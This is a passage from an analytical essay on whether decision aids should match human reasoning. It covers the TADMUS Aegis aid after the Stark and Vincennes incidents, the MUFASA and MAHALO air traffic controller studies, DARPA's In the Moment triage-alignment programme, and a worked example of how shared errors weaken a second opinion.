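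Woods calls an arrangement redundant if the machine and the person solve the same problem separately and compare answers. This may help when people are inconsistent or forget things. But a partner with different but overlapping knowledge can contribute more, if the two can combine what they know. Woods judges the pair by whether it performs better than either member could alone. He cites modelling work in which a badly matched pair did no better than the machine by itself, and possibly worse. The machine therefore needs enough in common with the person for them to work on the problem together, but it does not have to think like the person.

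Woods's argument is stronger as criticism than as proof of the alternative, because advising computer users is very different from war. He also accepts full automation where the environment is too dangerous for people. Language models have made one of his demands easier to meet, because they readily answer questions about what would happen if a commander chose a different action. However, their answers may not reflect how they reached a recommendation.

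### Fit between the whole arrangement and its environment

C. Anthony Pfaff, a research director at the US Army War College, reaches a similar position from a different starting point. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which the work is spread across the crew, charts and instruments. Pfaff sees knowledge as coming from soldiers, sensors and software together. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as unusual because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, and they set the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The model revises its analysis as evidence arrives.

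Armies usually ask whether a model is reliable. Pfaff thinks this works well enough for a program that identifies tanks but badly for plans and predictions. A plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. Staffs may then judge the output by how well it agrees with their own experience, but this can reinforce their existing biases.

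He proposes to judge the fit between the whole human-machine system and the environment it has to work in, under three headings:

- Representational fit is about the picture of the battlefield. Evaluators would ask whether it is accurate at a useful level of detail, whether it shows how uncertain it is, and whether collecting the data gives away the unit's position.
- Inferential fit is about the explanations that people and machines produce together. They should account for the evidence, agree with what the staff knows from other sources, and be good enough to act on.
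- Adaptive fit is about what happens next: whether decisions turn out well, and whether the system learns from the results and reconsiders its options and goals.

Commanders and staffs would score these in every decision cycle and watch for decline. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) compares this with how soldiers already judge a combat force, by whether all its parts work together where it has to fight. He contrasts it with treating the model as a staff officer whose estimate is either accurate or not.

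Pfaff thinks commanders can use a system without a complete explanation of how it works. They already rely on tools they do not understand, and they trust these tools because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check the results. He is more worried that an opaque system changes what the staff notices and treats as important. An officer can check a wrong answer more easily than notice what is missing from the staff's shared picture of the situation.

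The proposal partly shares the problem that Pfaff finds in reliability, since he concedes that nobody can completely judge a decision until after it has been carried out. It also needs many decisions to be useful. Over hundreds of targeting cycles, good and bad luck may roughly cancel out and leave a useful trend, but a corps that plans one major offensive a year will not get enough cycles for that.

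The other weakness is Pfaff's use of "cognitive resonance", which he takes from Putnoki and Orosz. They define it as the degree to which a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). This is close to congruence of solution, which would rule out a surprise like the Marsh. Elsewhere, Pfaff warns against trusting output just because it agrees with experience, and he praises General Grant's campaign at Vicksburg, where Grant saw possibilities that others, including his subordinate Sherman, did not. To be compatible with those views, resonance would have to mean that the commander can understand a recommendation, even an unexpected one.

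### A rule with two halves

Cohen and colleagues had already combined the arguments for and against matching in one rule. They were working for the US Air Force on displays for fighter cockpits, where a pilot and a computer may have only a few seconds to solve a problem together. Their rule is that a display should fit how the user prefers to represent knowledge and solve problems, while guarding against the biases that come with those methods.

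The reason for the first half is that pilots should be able to read a display more quickly and accurately if it is organised the way they think, and can more easily add something the computer does not know. The second half is based on how people think about unfamiliar situations. According to Cohen and colleagues, a pilot who meets an unexpected threat builds a mental model out of familiar parts, such as the aircraft, the missile sites and the terrain, and imagines how they will interact. The model works rather like a picture, with parts arranged as they are in the real scene, so the pilot can see some conclusions without applying a rule of logic. For example, a pilot who ranks three types of missile along a line from least to most dangerous can see how the first compares with the last.

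However, a picture has to be definite. Suppose a pilot knows that base A is west of bases B and C, but not how B and C are placed relative to each other. Any picture of the three in a row has to put either B or C further west. The pilot could keep both pictures in mind, but every new uncertainty multiplies the number of pictures. Treating B and C as a single place works only if the difference between them doesn't matter. Adding symbols for the missing information makes the picture harder to read. Cohen and colleagues think that people most often assume one arrangement and plan to revise it if necessary. People may then forget that they made an assumption and feel more certain than they should.

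The same thing happens with values. In another of their examples, a pilot has three tactics. Tactic C is the safest, followed by B and then A. Tactic B uses the least time and fuel, followed by C and then A. The pilot can reject A, which is worst on both counts, but cannot rank B against C without deciding how much risk an hour or a tank of fuel is worth. A display that lists the tactics in a single order would be easy to read because it settles that trade-off for the pilot, probably without showing that it has done so.

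This is why the second half of the rule limits the first. A display that completely matched the pilot's mental model would show one definite picture with the same hidden assumption in it. To reveal the assumption, the display has to include something the pilot's model leaves out, such as a second possible position for base B, so it no longer matches. The standard mathematical remedy is even further from the pilot's thinking, because it averages over the possibilities and gives a result that corresponds to no situation the pilot could meet. A designer therefore has to accept some loss of congruence and speed wherever the user's way of thinking is likely to mislead.

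The rule began as a design hypothesis. The study behind it lasted six months and involved only three experienced Air Force pilots. The researchers interviewed the pilots, built trial displays from what they said, and asked the same three to rate the displays. Such ratings can show that pilots like a display, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

Designers also need to know which habits are really biases. In his chapters in *Decision Making in Action*, Cohen challenges the usual claims about bias and says that aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer. Story building is one such strategy. Klein cites Cohen's point that people can reasonably explain away a few facts that do not fit a story, but may lose count of how many. An aid could have let the captain in the Gulf build his story in his own way while counting the facts he explained away.

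## A naval decision aid built on commanders' own reasoning

After two disasters in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy built an aid of this kind for officers who defend warships against aircraft. It came out of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which also worked on training. The designers used a study of how officers judged threats to build displays that suited their way of thinking, then watched experienced crews work with and without the displays in a simulator.

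### Two opposite mistakes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 of its crew. Hunt and Arevalo (2022) put the number of wounded at 21 and report Iraq's explanation that the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian tanker. The crew had been tracking the fighter. According to the formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) has since released, the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence under the captain, assumed it would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles. The officer thought an attack unlikely, although an Exocet has a range of about 38 nautical miles. The captain was in his cabin, and the Stark never fired a weapon. The investigators concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety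 After Stark Attack*.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. They were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used and flew towards the ship. The crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter, got no answer to their warnings and shot it down. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

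According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for less than five of those minutes, and he was also directing the fight with the boats. Near the end, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the petty officer's reports without checking his own console readout, which would have shown the climb. The adviser later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A medical team suggested that the petty officer was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that did not fit.

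Senior commanders disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or descending. But Crowe wanted better displays for Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, so that a captain could pick out crucial information quickly. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crist suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews.

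*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names both incidents as the impetus for TADMUS. An aid that made officers quicker to fire might have saved the Stark but not the airliner, and one that made them slower would have had the reverse effect. The designers therefore had to help officers tell dangerous aircraft from harmless ones.

### How the officers decided

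The study of officers' thinking came from Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. They interviewed 31 people with Aegis experience, collected accounts of 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions in them. Of these, 103 were about working out what was going on and 80 were about choosing what to do.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) summarises the results. Officers matched what they saw to patterns they already knew in 87% of the transactions that went into assessing a situation, and built a story to explain it in 12%. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a crew may use force. (Hutchins and her co-authors give the last two figures as 13% and 95%.) These results are close to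 what Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions predicts. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers meant only 20 of the 80 actions to end the incident. They took the rest to get more information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position.

The percentages are based on people's memories of past incidents. The interview method came from naturalistic decision making, so researchers from another tradition might have classified the same accounts differently. The percentages also measure how often officers used each strategy, which is a poor guide to how much was at stake. People build stories when the evidence conflicts, as the captain did when two Iranian fighters circled his cruiser, and those may be the cases in which a mistake is fatal.

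A common way of thinking may still be a poor one. Hutchins and colleagues describe a baseline test in which six pairs of experienced officers, one playing the captain and the other the tactical action officer, used a simulation of the existing equipment. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest in each. The researchers counted errors that might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, and found an average of 14. The officers carried out only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

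Many of these errors were failures of memory and attention. Officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, or recalled a climbing aircraft as descending. Others were errors of judgement, as when some officers kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout a scenario whatever new information arrived. Copying the officers' reasoning exactly would have copied that habit too. The designers instead kept the officers' strategies, reduced how much they had to remember, and tried to correct their biases. This approach is close to Cohen's two-part rule for cockpit displays.

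### One aircraft on the displays

Suppose an unidentified aircraft, labeled 7022 by the ship's computers, is approaching at 14,000 feet. Its height is weak evidence of its intent, because crews generally regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 as more suspect, and many fly in between. An officer with complete data would consider about twelve variables, several of which could fit an attacker or an airliner equally well. A minute later, 7022 is at 10,000 feet. On the older equipment, an officer would notice this rapid descent only by remembering the first height and subtracting the second, perhaps after checking three other aircraft in between.

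The track profile replaces this subtraction with a graph. A track is any aircraft or vessel that the ship's sensors are following. The profile plots its height against its distance from the ship, so the path of 7022 appears as a line sloping down towards the ship. The graph also shows the range of the ship's weapons and the greatest distance from which the aircraft might release its own. On the Vincennes, the line would have shown the aircraft climbing, which contradicted the shouted reports. Someone would still have had to look at the graph, but a slope is easier to read quickly than a column of numbers.

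The response manager sits directly below and uses the same distance scale. Each planned action, such as a radio warning or jamming, has a bar covering the distances at which it would be useful. A pointer moves along the bars as 7022 comes closer, so the officer can see whether there is still time for a warning or whether the ship should already be jamming. The actions come from the ship's standing orders.

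If the evidence conflicts and there is time to think, the officer can turn to the module called basis for assessment. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, trace it to a theory of how people assemble contradictory evidence into explanations, which psychologists had developed by studying jurors. The module shows the program's own assessment of the aircraft, the evidence for and against it, and what the officer would have to assume to accept it. The officer can then look at the alternative. For 7022, the entries might be these:

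| | 7022 is a threat | 7022 is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Descending towards the ship; no answer to radio calls | Inside a civilian air corridor |
| Evidence against | Inside a civilian air corridor | Descending towards the ship; no answer to radio calls |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; the pilot is using the corridor as cover | The pilot cannot hear the calls and has a harmless reason to descend |

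The assumptions show the officer what to check. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, a commander sees that the case for a threat depends on the aircraft carrying a weapon, and sends a friendly aircraft to look. The list of evidence against the current assessment is meant to make it harder for the officer to hold on to a first impression.

This is still a simplified version of how people build stories. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the module has a fixed set of possible conclusions and each piece of data points to one of them. The captain who held his fire in 1988 settled on harassment as the explanation. A module with only the categories "threat" and "non-threat" could have laid out his evidence, but he would still have had to think of that explanation himself.

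Another module, comparison to normal values, did some of the recognition for the officer. It compared eight of the aircraft's characteristics with templates for threats and non-threats, and used coloured squares to show which ones fitted. Moving the cursor over a square brought up details. For example, a radar signal might be identified as a Cyrano IV, which is associated with the Mirage F-1 and the Exocet, the aircraft and missile used in the attack on the Stark. A priority list ranked all the tracks that needed attention, so that an officer absorbed in one would be less likely to miss another.

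### The experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team went through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and little time, two with the aid and their usual equipment and two with only the usual equipment. The researchers varied the order so practice would not favour either condition. Comparing each team with itself makes good use of a small sample.

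The researchers paused at set points to ask each team which tracks mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle points, but there was no clear difference at the late one, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. Recognising a threat sooner is still valuable because it gives a crew more ways to respond.

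Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. But they issued just as many warnings and were just as likely to illuminate an aircraft (point a fire-control radar at it). The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would take more of these provocative steps later. Several of their experts argued afterwards that the measure might not be informative, since a commander could reasonably decide not to provoke an ambiguous aircraft. That may be true, but it is a reason to disregard the result, not evidence that the aid made the officers more restrained.

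The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66% of the time. The features they used most were the track profile, the response manager and a summary of each track's data. They said the aid's basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to consult it, and they rated it highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

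This last rating is the only result that bears directly on what happened to Flight 655, and it is an opinion. The paper does not compare how often teams fired on harmless aircraft with and without the aid. The measured improvement in timely defence is more relevant to the Stark, whose crew began to prepare too late. According to the abstract, the aid also increased confidence and reduced workload, but the results include no measurements of either.

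### Other explanations for the improvement

The designers concluded that displays consistent with officers' natural strategies give them the most useful support. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it compared the new displays only with the old equipment. Nobody tested an aid that presented the same data just as clearly but used a different strategy, such as calculating the probability that each aircraft was hostile. If crews had done equally well with that aid, the benefit would not have come from matching their own reasoning.

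The teams' conversations suggest a simpler explanation. About a fifth of their messages were attempts to clear something up. With the aid, fewer of these were about speed and height, electronic signals or the general tactical picture, all of which the aid displayed. Messages about where a track was on the map, or whether it had responded to a warning, were as common as before. The tested version was not connected to the map and did not show how tracks had responded. Teams therefore asked fewer questions when the aid displayed the answer, and any clear display of the missing information should have the same effect.

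The designers had partly expected this. Hutchins and colleagues argue that graphics save people from arithmetic and searching for figures, which would be true however those people reach decisions. Rasmussen's followers could also claim the track profile as a success for their own approach, because it shows the aircraft's path together with the ranges of both sides' weapons, which are limits in the work itself.

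Morrison and his colleagues could not measure what each module contributed, because they lacked the resources to test them separately. The clearest evidence about a single module does not favour close imitation. The comparison to normal values module automated feature matching, the strategy behind 87% of the assessments, more directly than any other module. Officers did not like it or use it as the designers had intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. The officers did like its details about radar signals, which they would otherwise have had to ask a colleague for. They also rated the track profile highly, which was built for feature matching too. Officers may have wanted the information needed to recognise a pattern but preferred to do the recognising themselves. They may also just have found the comparison module's coloured squares hard to use.

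The aid may have looked weaker in the test than it was because the officers had only limited practice with it and were experts who already coped well with their usual systems. The researchers thought that less experienced crews might benefit more.

### Who does the deciding

In the TADMUS papers, Hutchins and colleagues wanted algorithms that process information as people do in similar circumstances. Morrison and colleagues wanted an aid that would not filter or extensively process the data, and would leave as much of the decision-making as possible to the officers. These aims are hard to reconcile because the more closely a program imitates an officer's reasoning, the more of that reasoning it can do before the officer sees anything.

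The designers tried to reconcile the two by relying mainly on what they called status displays, which show the current situation, rather than command displays, which only tell the user what to do. Officers could also call up the raw data for any contact. But the aid still labelled aircraft as threats or non-threats, ranked them and selected the actions to list. The officers noticed this, and many asked to be able to overrule its priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and his colleagues thought one reason was that officers seemed to settle one point, such as how urgent a track was, and then reason from there. If the program gets that point wrong and the officer cannot change it, all the reasoning that follows is based on the error.

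The next version, DSS-2, drew on the officers' comments. It combined the map and the other displays on two touch screens, lengthened the priority list from 10 tracks to 18, and let users adjust the actions and their timing in the response manager. An arrow now showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a feature Crowe had asked the Navy to consider in 1988. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998), a later account of the original experiment, said that much remained to be learned about designing such systems and training people to use them.

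*The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making* (St. John, 1998), a follow-up study, tested the response manager separately. St. John showed 16 naval officers printed snapshots of eight aircraft and gave them up to 15 seconds to order a response to each. The officers saw every snapshot with each of three lists of options. The first list was the same for all aircraft and ran from mild measures to aggressive ones. The second contained only the options that suited the aircraft's presumed identity, so a presumed civilian aircraft had five mild options. The third showed all the options and marked the suitable ones in colour. St. John told the officers that the lists were suggestions and that they could order anything, or nothing.

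For presumed civilian aircraft, the officers gave milder orders when they saw only the mild options than when they saw the full list. Those who had served as captains or tactical action officers were influenced as much as the rest. All of them rated the aircraft as equally threatening whichever list they saw. When the program showed the full list and recommended the mild options by highlighting them, the officers' orders were much the same as with the plain full list. For presumed enemy aircraft, the lists made no significant difference, although an earlier experiment by St. John and a colleague had found an effect.

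These results fit poorly with the theory behind the aid. St. John points out that an expert who recognises a situation and recalls the right response should not need a list or follow one. Some officers instead ran a finger down the options and decided on each in turn. The officers saw still pictures for only a few seconds, so the effect might be weaker on a ship, where a crew can follow an aircraft for several minutes. St. John scored how aggressive the orders were, not whether they were right. A short list of mild options could protect an airliner, but it could also slow a crew's response to a Mirage mistaken for one.

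The officers could see the problem. When St. John asked ten of them which list they would want on watch, seven chose the full list with colours, three chose the plain full list, and nobody chose the short one. St. John suggested using the effect to improve officers' thinking by adding reminders to the list, such as "consider alternative explanations for aircraft behavior".

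## Whether people work better with machines that solve problems their way

Air traffic control lets researchers test more cleanly than the TADMUS experiment did whether people benefit when a machine matches their own approach. Controllers watch for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, and resolve them by telling one or both pilots to change heading, speed or height. A conflict usually has several safe solutions, and controllers prefer different ones. Researchers can therefore keep the traffic and the display the same and change only whose solution the machine recommends.

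### Advice that replayed the controller's own solution

The first of these tests came from MUFASA, a European project on automation in air traffic control. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how researchers recorded the solutions of 16 experienced controllers in a simulation that repeated the same conflict between aircraft four times without the controllers knowing it. In a later simulation, the controllers faced the conflict again, this time with advice that appeared to come from a machine. The advice was actually either a replay of the controller's own solution or a colleague's contrasting solution, which was also workable and safe.

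The researchers intended "strategic conformance", their term for this match, to cover both the reasoning and the answer. But the experiment used replays, which have no reasoning of their own, so it tested only whether a matching answer helps.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) report in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that air traffic controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it was conformal, meaning that it matched their own way of solving the problem. Faster responses help a controller who has many aircraft to watch. The benefit of higher acceptance is less clear, because a controller who rejected a colleague's safe solution for another safe one lost nothing.

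But according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers also rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), which they believed came from a machine.

### Why people reject their own solutions

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered whether controllers solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, whether they are biased against machines, and whether the display had shown them too little information about the advice.

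The evidence is strongest for inconsistency. Each controller solved a conflict between two crossing aircraft four times. Six consistently gave instructions to the same aircraft, and seven consistently turned an aircraft to the right, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. They were more consistent about whether the aircraft they picked passed behind or in front of the other. Seven always steered it behind, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. A replay fixes every detail, including which aircraft turns and by how many degrees, so it can look wrong to a controller whose only consistent choice is to pass behind.

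The controllers' stated preferences also did not match their habits. Seven controllers had consistently sent one aircraft (A) behind the other (B). When the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none of the seven gave that answer, and four said they would send B behind A. A designer who relied on interviews, as the TADMUS designers had, would have built these controllers a different "personal" machine from a designer who recorded their solutions.

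The test for bias against machines failed because the participants accepted almost all the advice. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, whatever the supposed source. In questionnaires they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and more like their own solutions, though both sources were given identical solutions. Some also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone that each suggestion would solve the conflict, which made the suggestions easy to accept.

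Nine trainees tested the display. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal suggestions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%), a difference that was not statistically significant. A test with so few people could only have detected a very large effect. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports no significant effect of conformance in nine trainees, but they are apparently the same nine, so this is not a second negative result.

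The trainees said that a richer diagram of the safe headings and speeds made the advice easier to understand, but they did not accept more of it. They also changed aircraft speeds more often when they used that diagram, so their own solutions depended partly on the display. Westin points out that solutions recorded with the plainer diagram may therefore not have matched what they would have done with the richer one.

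### Personal advice against optimised advice

A colleague's solution is a weak comparison, because nobody claims that it is better than the controller's own. A later project, MAHALO, compared personalized advice with the output of a program trained to find the best solution. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the project's trials in Italy and Sweden. The project's publications differ on whether 34, 35 or 36 controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden).

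Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise a program that handled routine traffic and suggested solutions to conflicts. The suggestions came from three models:

- The personal model imitated the individual controller.
- The group model imitated the controllers' average preferences.
- The optimised model ignored their records and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

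The researchers also varied transparency. The plainest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the safe and unsafe options, and the fullest added a text that gave the distance the program wanted to leave between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. Their agreement with the advice varied from one trial to the next:

| Trial | Which advice controllers agreed with most |
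|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
| Italy, second scenario | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first scenario | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, second scenario | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

Personal advice beat optimised advice in one of four trials and lost to it in another. The paper therefore overstates its evidence when it concludes that the study "demonstrated" that personalisation makes advice more acceptable.

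Part of the trouble was that the personal models were only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers did not have enough data to train a model for each person, so they built each one from patterns in that person's six solutions to a conflict, and most people's solutions had varied. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the "personal" advice was. The optimised model also behaved differently at the two sites. In Italy it suggested small, early turns and left roughly seven nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it waited much longer and left more than ten.

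The results make more sense without the labels. In all three trials with a clear preference, controllers agreed most with the advice they also rated closest to what they would have done. This fits the MUFASA finding. But the controllers gave the two ratings moments apart, and someone who likes a suggestion may be more likely to say they would have thought of it.

The distance between the aircraft seems to have mattered most. The researchers split the controllers at each site by how close their usual distance was to the one the optimised model aimed for. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the suggested distance alone, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Chance may explain some of the differences, because the groups had only seven or nine people and the researchers made many comparisons, but ten of the 11 significant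 differences favoured the closer half.

Transparency had no overall effect, and if anything it made controllers less positive. The researchers attribute this to the extra information showing controllers when the program's target distance differed from their own. They argue that transparency should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, and so should make them less likely to accept advice that does not.

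The project's guidelines for designers, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023), go further. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues think the most beneficial combination is personal advice with little explanation, because a system that is doing the right thing does not need to be transparent. But somebody has to know that it is doing the right thing, and these controllers seem to have judged that largely by their own preferences. A more cautious guideline recommends that systems look for the best solution, adjust it to the person where feasible, and give an explanation when it goes against the person's preference. Cocchioni and colleagues also want designers to check personalised systems against performance targets, since imitating a controller could make the traffic flow worse.

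### Matching a medic's priorities

Unlike the air traffic experiments, which matched answers, a programme called In the Moment is trying to match values. It is run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and uses triage dilemmas like the one about the thief. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, its manager Matt Turek explained that AI is usually evaluated by comparing its output with a correct answer, which is impossible when experts disagree about what is correct. The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm follows the priorities of a trusted person. DARPA (2023) hired the companies Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and a third company, CACI, to evaluate them.

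Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's method, in which a language model scores each option on attributes such as how far it favours the morally deserving, and a separate step uses the scores to choose. Kitware (2025) calculates alignment as one minus the difference between the person's value on an attribute and the program's average. If a medic's own choices put them at 0.7 and the program's choices average 0.6, alignment is 0.9. The calculation does not include whether the patients live. On this measure, Kitware's tuned program scored 31% better on average than an untuned one.

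The most relevant results come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, who report on 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how much a person favours patients who were not to blame for the situation
- how much they favour their own unit
- how they weigh their own safety
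- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

Each participant then saw decisions from a program tuned towards their priorities, an untuned program and one tuned away from their priorities. Participants trusted a program more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the untuned program or the one tuned towards their priorities, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because even participants who only slightly preferred the tuned program would have chosen it.

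A forced choice also prevents people from keeping the decision for themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 American and British adults the option of choosing no AI for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with the children. Participants chose this option 12% of the time when the AI would advise them and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

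The same experiment separated sharing a participant's values from reaching the conclusion those values favoured, which the triage studies combine. One advisor recommended the option that a participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another argued from the participant's values to the opposite option, and a third matched on both. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the one that shared their values but reached the opposite conclusion (40% of choices, against roughly 30% for each of the others). For new tasks this preference weakened, and no advisor was consistently ahead. The researchers inferred from a questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" option. But if the result holds for commanders, they may be willing to hear about a site like the Marsh, which the staff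 had ruled out, from a program that weighs time and casualties as they do.

Explanations have not reliably led people to reconsider a decision. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot for the DARPA programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Experts may also trust an AI more when it agrees with them, since Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

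British and American scientists ran further trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who either shared their priorities or did not, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This kept any prejudice against machines out of the results, but the trial therefore measured trust in a supposed human colleague. The announcement gave no results.

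The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the phase focuses on delegation with the human "off the loop", which goes beyond decision support. Kitware's 2026 account says that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85%. More delegation would count as progress toward that target even if the extra trust were undeserved. Delegating whole classes of decisions also requires a much closer match between person and machine than taking advice on one decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows mathematically that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of problem to a more accurate agent with quite different values, but that delegating every problem requires nearly identical values.

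Untuned models have priorities too. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred the priorities of several models from 1,248 versions of emergency triage cases by comparing each model's decisions with its own risk estimates. If a model puts the chance of an emergency at 10% and still sends the patient for urgent care, it is treating a missed emergency as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. The default priorities ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. When given other priorities, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed them closely over most of the range, while Claude models moved in the right direction but generally not far enough. A change of model like the one in Maven this year could therefore alter how much risk the software accepts without anyone deciding that it should.

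### Agreement as a check on errors

None of these experiments shows that matching produces better decisions. Both kinds of advice in MUFASA were safe by design, and the triage dilemmas had no right answer. The researchers measured whether people accepted advice from a machine, trusted it or delegated to it, and people can do all of these even when the machine performs badly. Westin warns that personalised systems can raise trust regardless of how reliable they are, and *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI should often detect excess trust and counter it.

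In their 2015 paper, Westin and his co-authors suggest that new software should at first closely match controllers' own solutions, then match them less closely as controllers come to trust it, so that they can learn better solutions from it. But seeing the software repeat their own solutions gives controllers no evidence of how good its different solutions are.

Matching also weakens the machine as a check. Suppose an officer and a program each get 10% of yes-or-no judgements wrong, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If half of each one's errors are shared, both will be wrong 5% of the time. Over 1,000 judgements, this gives:

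| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | Program copies the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| Only the officer wrong | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the program wrong | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

The officer always agrees with the copy and would probably rate it highly, but learns nothing from it. When the officer and the independent program agree, the chance that the officer is wrong falls from 10% to about 1%.

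However, an independent second opinion is useful only if the officer can tell better than chance which opinion to believe. The officer and the independent program disagree 180 times, and each is right in half of those cases. If the officer can only guess which is right, 90 of the disagreements end in a mistake. With the 10 shared errors, that makes 100 mistakes, the same number the officer would have made alone.

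A limited kind of congruence could still help. Suppose the independent program is so unfamiliar that the officer settles only 60% of disagreements correctly. The total is then 82 errors. A program that describes the problem in the officer's terms might share half the officer's errors but make disagreements easy enough to settle correctly 90% of the time, and the total would fall to 60. With other figures, the independent program would lead to fewer errors. These percentages are invented, and the air traffic and triage experiments did not measure the real ones. The best design would use the officer's categories but draw on different evidence, so that disagreements are common enough to reveal errors and easy to settle.

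### From air traffic control to combat

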